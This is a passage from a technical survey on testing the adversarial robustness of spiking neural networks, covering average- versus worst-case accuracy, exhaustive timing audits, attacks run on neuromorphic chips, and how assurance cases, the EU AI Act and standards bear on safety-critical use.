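The two terms differ by 1 when V is at or above the threshold, and both are zero when V is at least 1 below it. If the neuron resets by subtracting the threshold from its potential, the reset needs only addition and subtraction. A developer could therefore write out all the time steps as one large ReLU network and give it to an existing tool. Direct encoding suits this approach well because a pixel budget is a range for each input value.

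The tool would also consider inputs with fractional grey levels, for which the formula can produce fractions of a spike. A proof of robustness would still be valid, because it also covers all the whole-number inputs, but a reported counterexample might not occur in the real network. With 512 hidden neurons and 64 time steps, the translated network would have 65,536 ReLU units in the hidden layer alone. Neither tool's paper tests such a translation, and the bounds may widen from step to step, as they do in S-IBP.

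## Average-case and worst-case results

Papers on SNNs use "robustness" for several measures, and the same network can do well on one and badly on another. A search that tries every permitted change and records each outcome, instead of stopping at the first harmful one, gives several of these measures exactly. Dikmen ran such a search on a speech classifier in *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026). Tiny timing changes slightly raised the classifier's average accuracy, but for almost one in six of the recordings it had recognised correctly, at least one such change caused an error.

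### What the figures measure

Average-case accuracy is the expected share of correct answers when the changes to the input are random. Worst-case accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly under every permitted change, including no change at all. For n test inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ,

average case = (1/n) · Σ P(f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ)

worst case = (1/n) · Σ 1(f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every permitted δ)

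The average weights each change δ by how likely it is, while the worst case covers every change the budget allows, however unlikely. If only one in a million allowed changes to an input is harmful, that input barely affects the average but counts as a full error in the worst case.

Accuracy under a single attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and accuracy under random noise can be far higher than both. A CIFAR-100 network trained with *MPD-SGR* was 70.42 per cent accurate on clean images and 64.21 per cent accurate with uniform random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel value. Under seven-step PGD with a limit of 8/255, or about 0.03, its accuracy was 9.03 per cent. If both sizes refer to the same pixel scale, the noise limit was about three times the PGD limit, but the noise reduced accuracy by only about a tenth as much. The paper nevertheless lists random noise as a type of attack.

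The worst case can also mean the worst class, trained network or configuration. Spiking Speech Commands contains recordings of 35 spoken commands that a model of the inner ear has converted into events. On this dataset, Dikmen's classifier was 84.62 per cent accurate overall but recognised only 57.84 per cent of the recordings in its worst class. Each class has about 580 test recordings on average, so chance accounts for only a few percentage points of that gap. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so the measured accuracy on the worst of its 100 classes will be low partly by chance.

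Networks trained in the same way also differ if they start from different seeds, the numbers that fix the random starting weights and other random choices. *SpikCTU* (2026) lists results for five seeds of a small speech network. On a set of spoken digits, accuracy without any attack ranged from 94.79 to 96.60 per cent, with a mean of 95.51, and the headline result was the highest of the five.

### Combining attacks input by input

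An attacker who can try several attacks, such as one with several surrogates, needs only one to succeed. Suppose a network classifies ten inputs correctly and a tester tries two attacks on each.

| Attack | Inputs lost | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 70% |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 70% |
| A or B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 40% |

If both attacks had succeeded on the same three inputs, the combined figure would have been 70. In general, if a network has clean accuracy c, and accuracies a and b under two separate attacks, its accuracy against both together is at least a + b − c (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. Readers cannot work out the exact figure from published totals because it depends on which inputs each attack broke.

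Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues report both average-case and worst-case results in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network using single-step FGSM with 19 different ways of approximating the gradient. Accuracy was 54.81 per cent under the attack using the surrogate gradient from training, and 50.40 per cent under the most effective single attack. When they counted an image as misclassified if any of the 19 attacks succeeded, accuracy fell to 41.1 per cent. Accuracy averaged 69 per cent across the 19 separate attacks, but a sensible attacker would not choose among them at random.

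Even these combined figures do not combine different attacks. With all the surrogates, PGD reduced the same network's accuracy to 26.1 per cent, and the strongest version of Auto-PGD reduced it to 21.1 per cent. The gradient-free Square Attack reduced it to 36.3 per cent after 5,000 queries. An attacker who tried all three would reduce it to 21.1 per cent or less.

Combining results also removes contradictions between short and long attacks, just as it can remove those between small and large budgets. In one CIFAR-100 test by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, a comparison network kept 8.30 per cent accuracy after seven PGD steps but 9.62 per cent after ten.

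Adding another attack helps most if it calculates gradients differently. Lin and Sengupta (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*, studied SNNs whose training sends error signals back through fixed random matrices instead of the network's own weights. These networks looked more robust than ordinary ones when the attacker used the same random matrices to calculate gradients. Lin and Sengupta then copied the trained weights into an SNN of the same structure and calculated gradients through those weights, which made the attacks much stronger. The copy had the same weights and neurons as the original, so the earlier attacks had failed because of their gradients.

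Networks with random spikes need an extra check. Suppose such a network misclassifies an input in one run out of ten without any attack. If a tester tries 20 ineffective attacks on that input, running each once, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will appear to succeed. The tester should therefore rerun each apparent success several times and compare its error rate with the rate for the unaltered input.

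### Every small timing change to 100 recordings

Dikmen's main audit used one trained network with 3.3 million weights, based on the published SpikeSCR design. The network receives each recording as a grid of counts with 140 channels and 5-millisecond time bins. Dikmen selected 100 recordings from the validation set, two or three per command, without regard to the classifier's predictions.

A permitted change moves one count to the bin before or after it in the same channel. An average recording holds roughly 8,300 counts, so each change affects about 0.01 per cent of them. If O cells of the grid contain at least one count, and B of those cells lie in the first or last time bin and can send a count in only one direction, the number of different altered inputs is

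N = 2 · O − B

This gave between 3,633 and 12,014 inputs per recording and 725,070 in total, and Dikmen ran each one separately. As in the exhaustive search on digits, a recording is proved robust within the budget if no change causes a failure, but Dikmen also kept the results after finding a failure.

| Effect on the answer | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 699,250 | 96.44% |
| Correct to wrong | 5,157 | 0.71% |
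| Wrong to correct | 9,031 | 1.25% |
| Wrong to another wrong answer | 11,632 | 1.60% |

The classifier recognised 84 of the 100 unaltered recordings. If each recording undergoes one randomly chosen change, the classifier's expected accuracy rises from 84.00 to 84.54 per cent. Changes that cause errors lower it by about 0.81 percentage points, and changes that correct errors raise it by about 1.35.

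Thirteen of the 84 correctly recognised recordings had at least one harmful change, so worst-case accuracy is 71 per cent. Nine of the 16 misrecognised recordings had at least one change that corrected the answer. Accuracy on these recordings therefore lies between 71 and 93 per cent, depending on the distribution of such changes, and is 84.54 per cent for one distribution.

Five recordings accounted for 93.21 per cent of the harmful changes, and two accounted for 68.47 per cent. One recording had only a single harmful change among 6,941.

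The count of 13 is exact for these recordings but only a rough guide to others. If the 84 were a random sample, the true share of vulnerable recordings could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 25 per cent. Dikmen also used the validation set to choose the best version of the network during training, so accuracy on that set may slightly overstate accuracy on new recordings.

The budget is the smallest possible on this grid, and any larger budget that includes these changes could lower the 71 per cent but not raise it. The budget does not model sensor jitter, because a real delay may leave a count in the same bin or move many counts at once.

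Measuring disturbance inside the network cannot replace checking its answers. Of the changes that left the answer the same, 88 per cent still altered the output of the network's last block. Among changes that altered this output, the size of the alteration was almost unrelated to how far the correct answer's lead moved, with a median correlation of 0.05.

### What a limited search would have missed

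If a recording has one harmful change among 7,250, a tester who tries 100 different changes at random has a 1.4 per cent chance (100/7,250) of finding it. A 95 per cent chance would take about 6,890 trials. For the most vulnerable recording in the audit, eight trials are enough, which implies that about a third of its changes are harmful.

Dikmen used the complete record to work out how many of the 13 vulnerable recordings would have been found by searches that use less computation. The random search spreads its trials evenly over the 84 correctly recognised recordings. The margin-guided search spends all its trials on the 21 recordings where the winning class had the smallest lead. The mixed search divides its trials equally between these two methods.

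The gradient searches rank the possible changes to each recording and try the most promising first. If g is the gradient of a rival class's score minus the winner's, moving a count from bin t to bin t + 1 is predicted to change that difference by g(t + 1) − g(t). One version considers only the runner-up, while another considers all 34 rival classes and how far each is behind the winner.

| Total trials | Random | Margin-guided | Mixed | Gradient, runner-up | Gradient, all rivals |
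|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 840 | 3.71 | 6.03 | 5.22 | 4 | 4 |
| 8,400 | 7.61 | 9.42 | 8.91 | 7 | 8 |
| 84,000 | 10.30 | 11.05 | 10.75 | 11 | 11 |

The decimals in the table are expected numbers, because the first three searches involve chance. No search in the table would have found all 13 vulnerable recordings, even with 1,000 trials per recording. The margin-guided search never tests one of them, which had the 44th-smallest lead. Its success also depends on the cutoff. With 8,400 trials on only the nine recordings with the smallest leads, the expected number found falls to 6.25, fewer than for random search.

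For two recordings, the runner-up gradient search ranked the first harmful change 4,509th and 5,612th. It would have needed 461,380 trials to find all 13, which is 73 per cent of all the changes to correctly recognised recordings. A tester without the complete record would not have known to stop there. However, both gradient searches calculate gradients only once, on the unaltered recording. Dikmen did not test iterative attacks, which might do better.

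### Two networks with nearly the same accuracy

Dikmen also audited two smaller SNNs that differed only in their training seed. These networks use 700 channels and 10-millisecond bins, which gives 1,297,705 permitted changes to the same 100 recordings.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the whole validation set | 72.28% | 72.53% |
| Changes that alter the answer | 3,564 | 18,566 |
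| Harmful changes | 790 | 15,773 |
| Recordings recognised, of 100 | 73 | 75 |
| Recognised recordings with a harmful change | 6 | 5 |
| Worst-case accuracy | 67% | 70% |

Network B has 5.21 times as many answer-changing shifts as network A and 20 times as many harmful ones, yet its worst-case accuracy is slightly higher. Four recordings account for almost all of B's harmful shifts. A misrecognises these four even without a shift, so no shift to them can count as harmful for A. On the 67 recordings that both networks recognise, A has 248 harmful shifts and B has 13.

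Counting harmful changes can thus penalise a network for getting difficult inputs right. The difference in worst-case accuracy is only three recordings, too small to show that B is more robust in general.

### Batch order and processor

Testers usually process many inputs together in a batch to save time. In the published SpikeSCR code, batching can change the network's outputs because the attention layers rearrange the data so that a neuron's membrane potential accumulates values from different recordings in the batch.

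Dikmen reversed the order of the recordings within batches of up to 256, which changed the classifier's predictions for 531 of the 9,981 validation recordings. Accuracy fell only from 86.33 to 85.86 per cent, because 205 correct predictions became wrong while 158 wrong ones became correct. The other 168 changed from one wrong prediction to another. When Dikmen kept the recordings separate at the two affected stages, reversing the order no longer changed any score.

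Batching also adds empty time bins to the end of shorter recordings to match the longest one in the batch. This padding changed 344 answers even when the classifier processed each recording alone. The original batched version gave different answers from unpadded single processing on 619 recordings, or 6.2 per cent, although their accuracies differed by only 0.25 points. The batched version also misrecognised two of the 13 vulnerable recordings without any timing change.

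A robustness test run in batches may therefore examine a different function from the one a device uses when it processes one command at a time. With this code, the other recordings in the batch also affect the network's output, and the attack budget does not include their effect.

The choice of processor mattered far less. Dikmen reran on a CPU all 25,820 shifts that had changed the answer on the GPU, and the two processors gave the same answer for 25,794 of them. The same 13 recordings remained vulnerable. Dikmen did not rerun the 699,250 shifts that had left the answer unchanged on the GPU, so the audit could have missed shifts that are harmful only on the CPU.

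### Which figure to use

Average-case accuracy is the natural measure when disturbances are random rather than chosen to cause errors. A developer can use it to predict how often the device will fail. Sampling estimates it with a known margin of error, which attack results lack. If the true accuracy is about 85 per cent, for example, 10,000 independent trials estimate it to within about 0.7 points.

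The random changes have to resemble those in actual use. *Burst Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) tests SNNs on adversarial pictures and on CIFAR10-C and ImageNet-C, two standard sets of pictures degraded by noise, blur and weather. Choosing uniformly among one-count shifts, as in Dikmen's average, is convenient but does not reproduce the errors of a known sensor.

Even without an attacker, rare failures matter if a device runs often. If one of 7,250 equally likely disturbances causes an error, the probability of at least one error in 10,000 independent uses is 75 per cent. A net gain in accuracy can also hide new errors on inputs that the network used to get right. An average should therefore come with separate rates for new errors and corrected errors.

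Worst-case accuracy is the right measure when an attacker can choose the change to the input, because an attacker who can find a harmful change can use it, however rare it is. It also helps when the distribution of disturbances is unknown, since expected accuracy cannot fall below it as long as the disturbances stay within the budget. Its weakness is that it gives the same weight to a recording with one harmful change as to one with thousands. For a device that faces both noise and attackers, a developer needs both average-case and worst-case accuracy.

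### How recent papers report results

Recent SNN defence papers usually report results for several attacks but seldom report how many inputs the network classifies correctly under all of them. In separate rows, *MPD-SGR* reports that one of its CIFAR-10 networks kept 8.44 per cent accuracy under PGD with ordinary surrogate gradients and 8.03 per cent under PGD with rate gradients. Some inputs that withstood one attack may have failed under the other, so accuracy against both could be anywhere from 0 to 8.03 per cent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also list their strongest attacks separately.

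*MPD-SGR* averages over five runs and Wang, Zhang and colleagues average over three, but their main tables do not show how much the runs differ. This matters most for close results, such as the 0.07-point lead of Wang, Zhang and colleagues' method over the penalty for dense gradients. Luu and Luu report spreads of 0.13 to 0.32 points for three undefended networks on CIFAR-100. If Wang, Zhang and colleagues' runs varied as much, a 0.07-point lead would not show that their method is better. *Burst Spiking Neural Networks* uses fixed seeds, which make a run easier to repeat but do not show how results vary between seeds.

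The main results of *MPD-SGR*, of Wang, Zhang and colleagues, and of Schmolli and colleagues do not include robust accuracy for each class. A reader therefore cannot tell whether a defence protects all classes or gains most of its accuracy on a few easy ones.

Publishing the outcome for every input would also make mistakes easier to find. The supplement to *MPD-SGR* lists the same 16 attack results for a CIFAR-10 network with two time steps, with and without adversarial training. This is almost certainly a copying error, but readers cannot work out the correct values from the totals alone.

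### A minimum report

Dikmen proposes that timing tests define the permitted change exactly, separate harmful changes from corrections, and state how many inputs have any harmful change and how concentrated these changes are. Together with the problems above, this suggests the following minimum for any SNN robustness test:

- The report gives the attack budget, the number of test inputs and the clean accuracy, and says whether success rates include inputs that the network had already misclassified.
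- It gives accuracy under each attack and under all attacks combined input by input. If the tester tried every permitted change, it calls the result exact, and otherwise an upper limit.
- It gives average accuracy under a stated type of random noise, with separate rates for harmful changes and corrections.
- For a training method, it lists results for at least five seeds, including the worst. For a product, it gives results for the trained network that the developer will actually install.
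- It gives the lowest robust accuracy of any class, with the number of test inputs in that class.
- It states the batch size, padding, numerical precision and processor, and checks a sample of results with one input at a time.
- It comes with a file that records which attacks succeeded on which inputs, so that others can add new attacks to the combined figure.

The last item is a small file. For 10,000 inputs and 20 attacks, it holds 200,000 yes-or-no entries, or about 25 kilobytes. Dikmen published the outcomes of all 725,070 changes, along with a program that rebuilds the paper's tables and checks 434 printed values against them.

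## Tests on neuromorphic chips

Most of the attacks, certificates and proofs described so far concern networks simulated on ordinary processors. A neuromorphic chip runs an altered copy of such a network, with less precise numbers and often different timing. An input may therefore fool the simulated network but not the chip, or the reverse. Few teams have run adversarial inputs on a chip. Zhang and colleagues, for example, tested their robot's robustness only in simulation, not on the Thruster-V2 chip.

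### Why a chip may give a different answer

Chips save memory and energy by storing each weight in a few bits. Suppose the neuron from the first table, with leak factor 0.5 and threshold 1, receives one spike per step through a weight of 0.57. In simulation it fires at step 4. A chip with 4-bit weights in steps of 1/8 rounds the weight to 0.625, so the neuron fires at step 3. With 8 bits the stored weight is 0.5703 and the neuron fires at step 4, as in simulation.

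Digital chips also round the potentials. If the chip counts in hundredths, the threshold is 100, the weight is 57, and the leak leaves 28.5 after step 1. A chip that rounds halves down reaches 57, 85 and 99, so the neuron stays silent at step 3. A chip that rounds halves up reaches 57, 86 and 100, so the neuron fires. Such differences matter most for potentials close to the threshold. They also somewhat reduce accuracy on unperturbed inputs. *Neuromorphic visual attention for Sign-language recognition on SpiNNaker* (2026) reports lower accuracy on the chip than in simulation and attributes the loss mainly to coarser weights.

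Differences in timing can also make a chip behave differently from a simulator. A simulator adds up all the inputs of a time step before it compares the total with the threshold, but an asynchronous chip updates the neuron whenever a spike arrives. Suppose the threshold is 1 and spikes with weights of 0.7, 0.6 and −0.5 belong to the same step. In the simulator, the total is 0.8 and the neuron does not fire. On the chip, the two positive spikes may arrive first, raising the potential to 1.3 and making the neuron fire. *Exploring the Limitations of Layer Synchronization in Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) found that in networks whose layers do not wait for each other, neurons could fire after receiving only a few of their inputs.

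Analogue chips add physical variation. *Neuromorphic Deployment of Spiking Neural Networks for Cognitive Load Classification* (2025) reports that behaviour on DYNAP-SE, which stores 3-bit weights, varied between trials with the same weights and input spikes. The circuits also differ from one another in lasting ways. *A Realistic Simulation Framework for Analog/Digital Neuromorphic Architectures* (2024) presents a simulator that includes this mismatch, but users still have to calibrate each chip by hand before they load a network. Digital hardware can be fully repeatable. In *Hardware-Software Co-Design for Event-Driven SNN Deployment on Low-Cost Neuromorphic FPGAs* (2026), each of 10,000 images received the same prediction in all five runs on a reconfigurable digital chip.

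Some chips can also change a network's weights during use. Renner, Sheldon and colleagues (2024), in *The backpropagation algorithm implemented on spiking neuromorphic hardware*, ran the standard training algorithm for neural networks on Intel's Loihi chip. If a network keeps learning after a robustness test, the result applies only to the weights it had during the test. An attacker who controls some of the inputs may be able to influence the later weights.

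### Adversarial examples on the Speck chip

Büchel, Lenz and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision*, ran adversarial examples on Speck2b, a prototype SynSense vision chip with 327,000 neurons, asynchronous circuits and a built-in event camera. The team believed this was the first such demonstration on neuromorphic hardware, although *Resiliency of SNN on Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2021) also reports tests of few-pixel attacks on the SpiNNaker chip.

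The team computed the attacks in simulation with SpikeFool, the older sparse attack mentioned earlier. SpikeFool estimates the nearest point at which the network's answer changes, keeps the number of altered entries small, and rounds the result to whole events. For the chip tests, they divided 200-millisecond pieces of gesture recordings into 100 time bins, attacked them, and added the new events to the original recordings. They ignored deletions, which were rare, and sent the events to the chip electronically instead of showing it a scene.

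On 777 recordings, the attack succeeded 93.28 per cent of the time in simulation and 88.05 per cent on the chip. Büchel and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from the 8-bit weights, from events the chip drops when too many arrive at once, and from converting time bins back into exact times. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of recordings out of 777, so both probably leave out recordings the network had already misclassified.

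The 88.05 per cent is a lower limit on the chip's vulnerability, because SpikeFool never used the chip's own responses. An attacker with a Speck2b could test each failed example on the chip and keep adjusting it. The successful attacks added a median of 903 events, or 9.3 per cent. Random faults are a much milder test. The image classification accuracy of the reconfigurable chip described above fell only from 87.40 to 86.31 per cent when it lost a quarter of its input spikes at random.

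#### Patches

Büchel and colleagues also made patches, blocks of events that an attacker can add to any recording to make the network classify it as a chosen gesture. They trained one patch for each of the 11 gesture classes and placed it at a random position within the area of the original gesture. The table shows the share of recordings that the network classified as the chosen gesture.

| Chosen gesture | Patch, simulation | Patch, chip | Random events, chip |
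|---|---|---|---|
| Hand clap | 90.3% | 94.0% | 43% |
| Right hand wave | 99.0% | 89.0% | 76.8% |
| Left hand clockwise | 49.7% | 35.9% | 9.0% |
| Arm roll | 63.6% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 | 77.0% | 67.7% | 20.1% |

For four of the 11 gestures, the patch worked better on the chip than in simulation, so a simulated success rate is not always a safe upper estimate of success on the chip. The arm-roll patch failed mainly because the chip did not process all the events. Most patch events came in a burst at the start of the recording. The team notes that a patch with fewer events could avoid this, so the 5 per cent success rate is weak evidence of the chip's robustness.

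The team inserted the patches into recorded data rather than physical scenes, and named real-world patches as the next step. Others have since attacked event cameras physically. *Can invisible physical events easily fool spiking neural networks?* (2025) describes light pulses that disturb an event sensor feeding an SNN and reports high success rates. *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors* (2025) presents patterned clothing that fools event-camera pedestrian detectors.

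### Attacks that use the chip's own responses

The best evidence on how much an attacker gains from having the chip comes from a conventional network. Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier on an analogue IBM chip that stores weights as electrical conductances. Because the programmed conductances never match the intended weights exactly, the team estimated the actual weights from each layer's recorded inputs and outputs, then computed gradients through a software copy that used those estimates.

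These attacks were more effective on the chip than attacks built using a general model of it. A test that only replays simulated examples can thus make an analogue chip look more robust than it is. The chip still withstood more attacks than a digital accelerator did, including attacks that need no gradient. As with rate encoding, some of that advantage may come from noise that disrupts the attacker's search. Lammie and colleagues also note that the adversarial inputs are specific to one chip, which makes it harder to attack many devices at once. This also means that test results from one analogue chip may not hold for another.

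Low precision is a reason to redesign an attack, even on digital hardware. In *breaking tinyml why quantized neural networks need domain specific security analysis*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) report that a two-step attack designed for low-precision conventional networks outperforms the best existing attacks.

Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2025), in *Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks*, developed one attack for individual inputs and one that produces a reusable patch. In 2026 they demonstrated adversarial vulnerability on a Loihi chip. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2026) describes their latest attacks, which add spikes to make the network do more work without changing its answer. On gesture recordings, an attack fitted to each input raised the estimated energy from 8.98 to 22.22 millijoules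 and left 98 per cent of the answers unchanged. A single fixed pattern for all recordings raised it to only 9.79 millijoules.

These energy figures are estimates, calculated by multiplying the number of spike operations by 23.6 picojoules, a published figure for Loihi. The calculation omits idle power and the energy used to update membrane potentials, so the relative increase in energy use on a real chip is probably smaller. A test that records only the network's answers would miss this kind of attack.

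### The Akida benchmark

Kaczmarek (2026), in *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics*, tested a defended SNN on BrainChip's Akida AKD1000, a commercial digital chip, with 4-bit weights. The network monitors simulated sensor data from a lunar rover and raises an alarm when something is wrong. The baseline uses rate encoding, fixed thresholds and a rule that keeps adjusting the weights according to the timing of spikes. Three defences then join it one after another:

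- The encoder represents the input as probabilities over several possible spike patterns, so a small shift in time changes them only gradually.
- Each neuron's threshold rises after a spike and then falls back, which suppresses rapid bursts.
- Connections whose weights have recently fluctuated a lot learn more slowly.

The table gives means over ten runs. An attack succeeds if the network classifies an anomaly as normal operation. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies that the network detects.

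| Configuration | F1 score without attack | PGD success | Jitter success | Energy per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.86 | 82.1% | 75.8% | 48.2 µJ |
| With new encoder | 0.85 | 45.9% | 35.0% | 51.4 µJ |
| With adaptive thresholds as well | 0.86 | 32.1% | 30.2% | 49.8 µJ |
| With all three defences | 0.87 | 18.7% | 25.1% | 45.1 µJ |

With all three defences, the network was harder to attack and used 6.4 per cent less energy than the baseline. Kaczmarek attributes the saving to spike activity, which fell to 0.94 of the baseline. This fits the figures well, since 0.94 times 48.2 is 45.3.

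#### Weaknesses of the energy figures

This close proportionality suggests that the figures exclude the power the chip draws when idle. A rover's battery must also supply that power, so the saving in total energy would be below 6.4 per cent. The figures also cover only the Akida board, while the new encoder runs on the host computer. When Kaczmarek added the encoder, the time spent outside the chip rose from 0.15 to 0.23 milliseconds per input. A host that draws more than about 39 milliwatts during those extra 0.08 milliseconds uses up the whole saving of 3.1 microjoules. The extra time disappears in the two later configurations, even though they still include the encoder.

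#### Weaknesses of the attacks

The PGD attack took ten steps of 0.01. From a clean start, that moves an input by at most 0.10, so tests with budgets of 0.10 and 0.15 are the same attack. Yet the success rate rose from 82.1 to 93.5 per cent on the baseline and from 18.7 to 35.4 per cent on the defended network. A random starting point could explain the difference, but the paper mentions none. Even with one, a perturbation that starts at −0.15 can get no further than −0.05 in ten steps. An attack that can use the full budget of 0.15 might therefore succeed more than 35.4 per cent of the time against the defended network.

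The timing attack is even weaker. The paper lists it as a white-box attack, but it only delays spikes at random by up to 3 milliseconds. The 25.1 per cent measures tolerance of random jitter, not of deliberately chosen shifts like those of Yu and colleagues. The paper does not give the length of an input window, so readers cannot tell how large 3 milliseconds is relative to it.

Kaczmarek describes no attack adapted to the defences. All three could interfere with an ordinary surrogate gradient, and Kaczmarek does not say whether the attacker's gradient included the new encoder and the moving thresholds. To adapt the attack, a tester would compute gradients through both and follow the earlier advice on attack length, averaging and gradient-free checks.

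The third defence cut PGD success by 13.4 points, although it changes only how connections learn. The weights must therefore have changed during the test or beforehand, and the order of the inputs may have affected the result. The paper does not state whether the weights were reset to the same values before each attack.

The definition of success leaves out false alarms, which an attacker could use to make a rover stop. It also does not separate anomalies missed because of the attack from those the network would have missed anyway. With an F1 score of 0.87, the network could miss up to 23 per cent of anomalies without an attack.

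Kaczmarek acknowledges that the study covers one chip and one kind of task, and that the savings may not carry over to closed-loop control or mapping. The attacks were digital, and he warns that physical attacks, such as dazzling a sensor, could produce different spike activity and change the energy use. The paper gives no simulated attack results for the same network, so the benchmark cannot show how much of the robustness is due to the chip.

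### Which tests to repeat on the device

Testing on the chip adds measurements of the device's actual outputs, how much they vary, and how the device handles bursts of events, but it does not make a weak attack stronger. The tester should first run unaltered inputs several times on the chip and compare the outputs with the simulator's. If the chip gives access to individual spikes, the tester should compare those too.

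If a digital chip matches an integer simulator spike for spike, most of the testing can stay in simulation. The attacks, certificates and solver proofs must use the rounded weights and the chip's rounding rule. Testers can also sweep thresholds and time windows in simulation, as long as they repeat the attacks for the setting used in the product.

If the chip and the simulation do not match, the tester should replay every saved adversarial input on the chip, including those that did not fool the simulated network, and then search for new ones on the chip without using gradients. For an analogue chip, the tester should also recover the effective weights, as Lammie and colleagues did, repeat each run, and test several chips.

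Exhaustive timing audits are worth repeating on chips that are fast enough. Running the 725,070 changes in Dikmen's speech audit would take about 15 minutes at the baseline's speed on Akida (1.25 milliseconds per input, including transfer). It would take four weeks at the SpikingNav encoder's speed on Thruster-V2 (3.4 seconds per image).

The tester should measure energy use, response time and dropped events on the device, both during attacks and in normal use. If the chip learns, the tester should restore the same weights before each attack and repeat the main attacks after a realistic period of learning.

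## What safety-critical use requires

Robust accuracy, certified radii and solver proofs all describe a network's behavior on particular inputs. A company that wants to put the network into a vehicle or robot has to justify the broader claim that the machine is safe enough where people will use it. Engineers usually set out this justification as an assurance case.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

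An assurance case begins with a claim about how a system will behave in stated conditions, for example that a warehouse robot will not run into anyone while driving at up to 2 metres per second in a lit aisle. The developer divides the claim into narrower ones and supports the narrowest with evidence such as test results and proofs. The developer also gives an argument for why this evidence justifies the original claim.

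One of the narrower claims might be that the robot's detector reports a person within three metres even if someone shines a light into the camera. Suppose the evidence is a failed attack that could add or delete up to 800 events. This evidence supports the claim only if a light cannot change more than 800 events and the attack's failure means that no harmful change exists within that limit. The attack results can be accurate without establishing either condition, so a reviewer has to examine the argument for both as closely as the figures.

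### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. One paragraph covers errors and faults. Another covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit vulnerabilities, and explicitly includes adversarial examples. It requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks. Tests with random noise alone would therefore be weak evidence of compliance.

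The article does not mention spiking networks, and it sets no attack budget or minimum robust accuracy. It requires providers to state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not its accuracy under attack. It leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage. Developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans.

Article 15 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it because standards and national authorities were not ready. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

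Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to many likely uses of SNNs, including cars, aircraft and, since the July 2026 amendment, machinery. For machinery, such as warehouse robots, the Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery rules, and these are to apply by 2 August 2028. For aviation, it must take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts rules on AI safety components.

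The amendment also lists codes that describe which AI systems an assessment body is competent to examine. It sorts most machine-learning systems by the data they process, such as text, audio or images. A spiking obstacle detector would probably get the same code as a conventional one, so the code would not show whether the assessors know how to attack an SNN. A separate code for emerging technologies applies only to those that no other code covers.

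### Aviation guidance and international standards

In a conference paper for September 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) lists robustness testing among the evidence a developer should provide. It suggests that authorities ask whether this evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will detect cyber threats after deployment. The paper does not mention adversarial examples or spiking networks.

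EASA's more detailed material is still guidance or proposals. Its 2024 concept paper covers machine learning that assists people or works with them. A proposed new issue, open for comment until 12 August 2026, adds highly automated systems that may operate with no human present (EASA, 2026). In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the chapter of the AI Act that contains Article 15. According to Unmanned Airspace, these cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to individual areas of aviation. The specifications for supervised learning would cover an SNN trained on labelled recordings.

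ISO/IEC 24029 deals specifically with the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, a 2021 technical report, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Its second part, from 2023, explains how to choose and apply formal methods to prove robustness properties, but does not set a level of robustness that a product must reach. An SNN developer who follows it still has to find a prover that supports spiking neurons.

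For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers unsafe behaviour that results from inadequate AI outputs, design errors and random hardware faults, and it calls for an assurance argument. Deliberate attacks fall mainly under a separate vehicle cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, so a carmaker has to connect the two. The published scopes of ISO/IEC 24029 and ISO/PAS 8800 do not mention spiking networks.

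### A verification proposal for satellites

Kumar TP and Agnihotri (2026), in *Neuromorphic Satellite Intelligence*, propose a verification scheme for spiking systems. They argue that event-driven systems that learn are a poor fit for DO-178C and DO-254, the aviation standards for software and hardware, because the standards assume deterministic software with a fixed function. Under DO-178C, developers trace requirements to code and tests, but a trained network's behaviour depends on weights that nobody derived from individual requirements. EASA describes the same difficulty for machine learning in general.

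The objection is strongest for chips that learn in orbit or whose spikes arrive in varying order. A frozen network on a repeatable digital chip is deterministic, so only the problem of tracing requirements remains.

The proposal has three layers:

- Equivalence checking would prove that the SNN, with learning switched off, behaves like a deterministic reference model.
- Probabilistic model checking would limit how far the weights can drift while the network learns.
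- Hardware-in-the-loop tests would run the real hardware in a simulated environment and inject faults like those that radiation causes.

Kumar TP and Agnihotri report no results from any of these layers and do not discuss adversarial inputs. Equivalence checking would not find adversarial inputs, because a chip that exactly matches its reference model is vulnerable to the same ones. But it would let developers attack the model and apply the results to the chip. Injected faults are random, so they test average-case behaviour.

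Existing tools for the model-checking layer handle around ten spiking neurons, whereas the proposed radiation-hardened chip has 64,000 neurons and 4 million connections.

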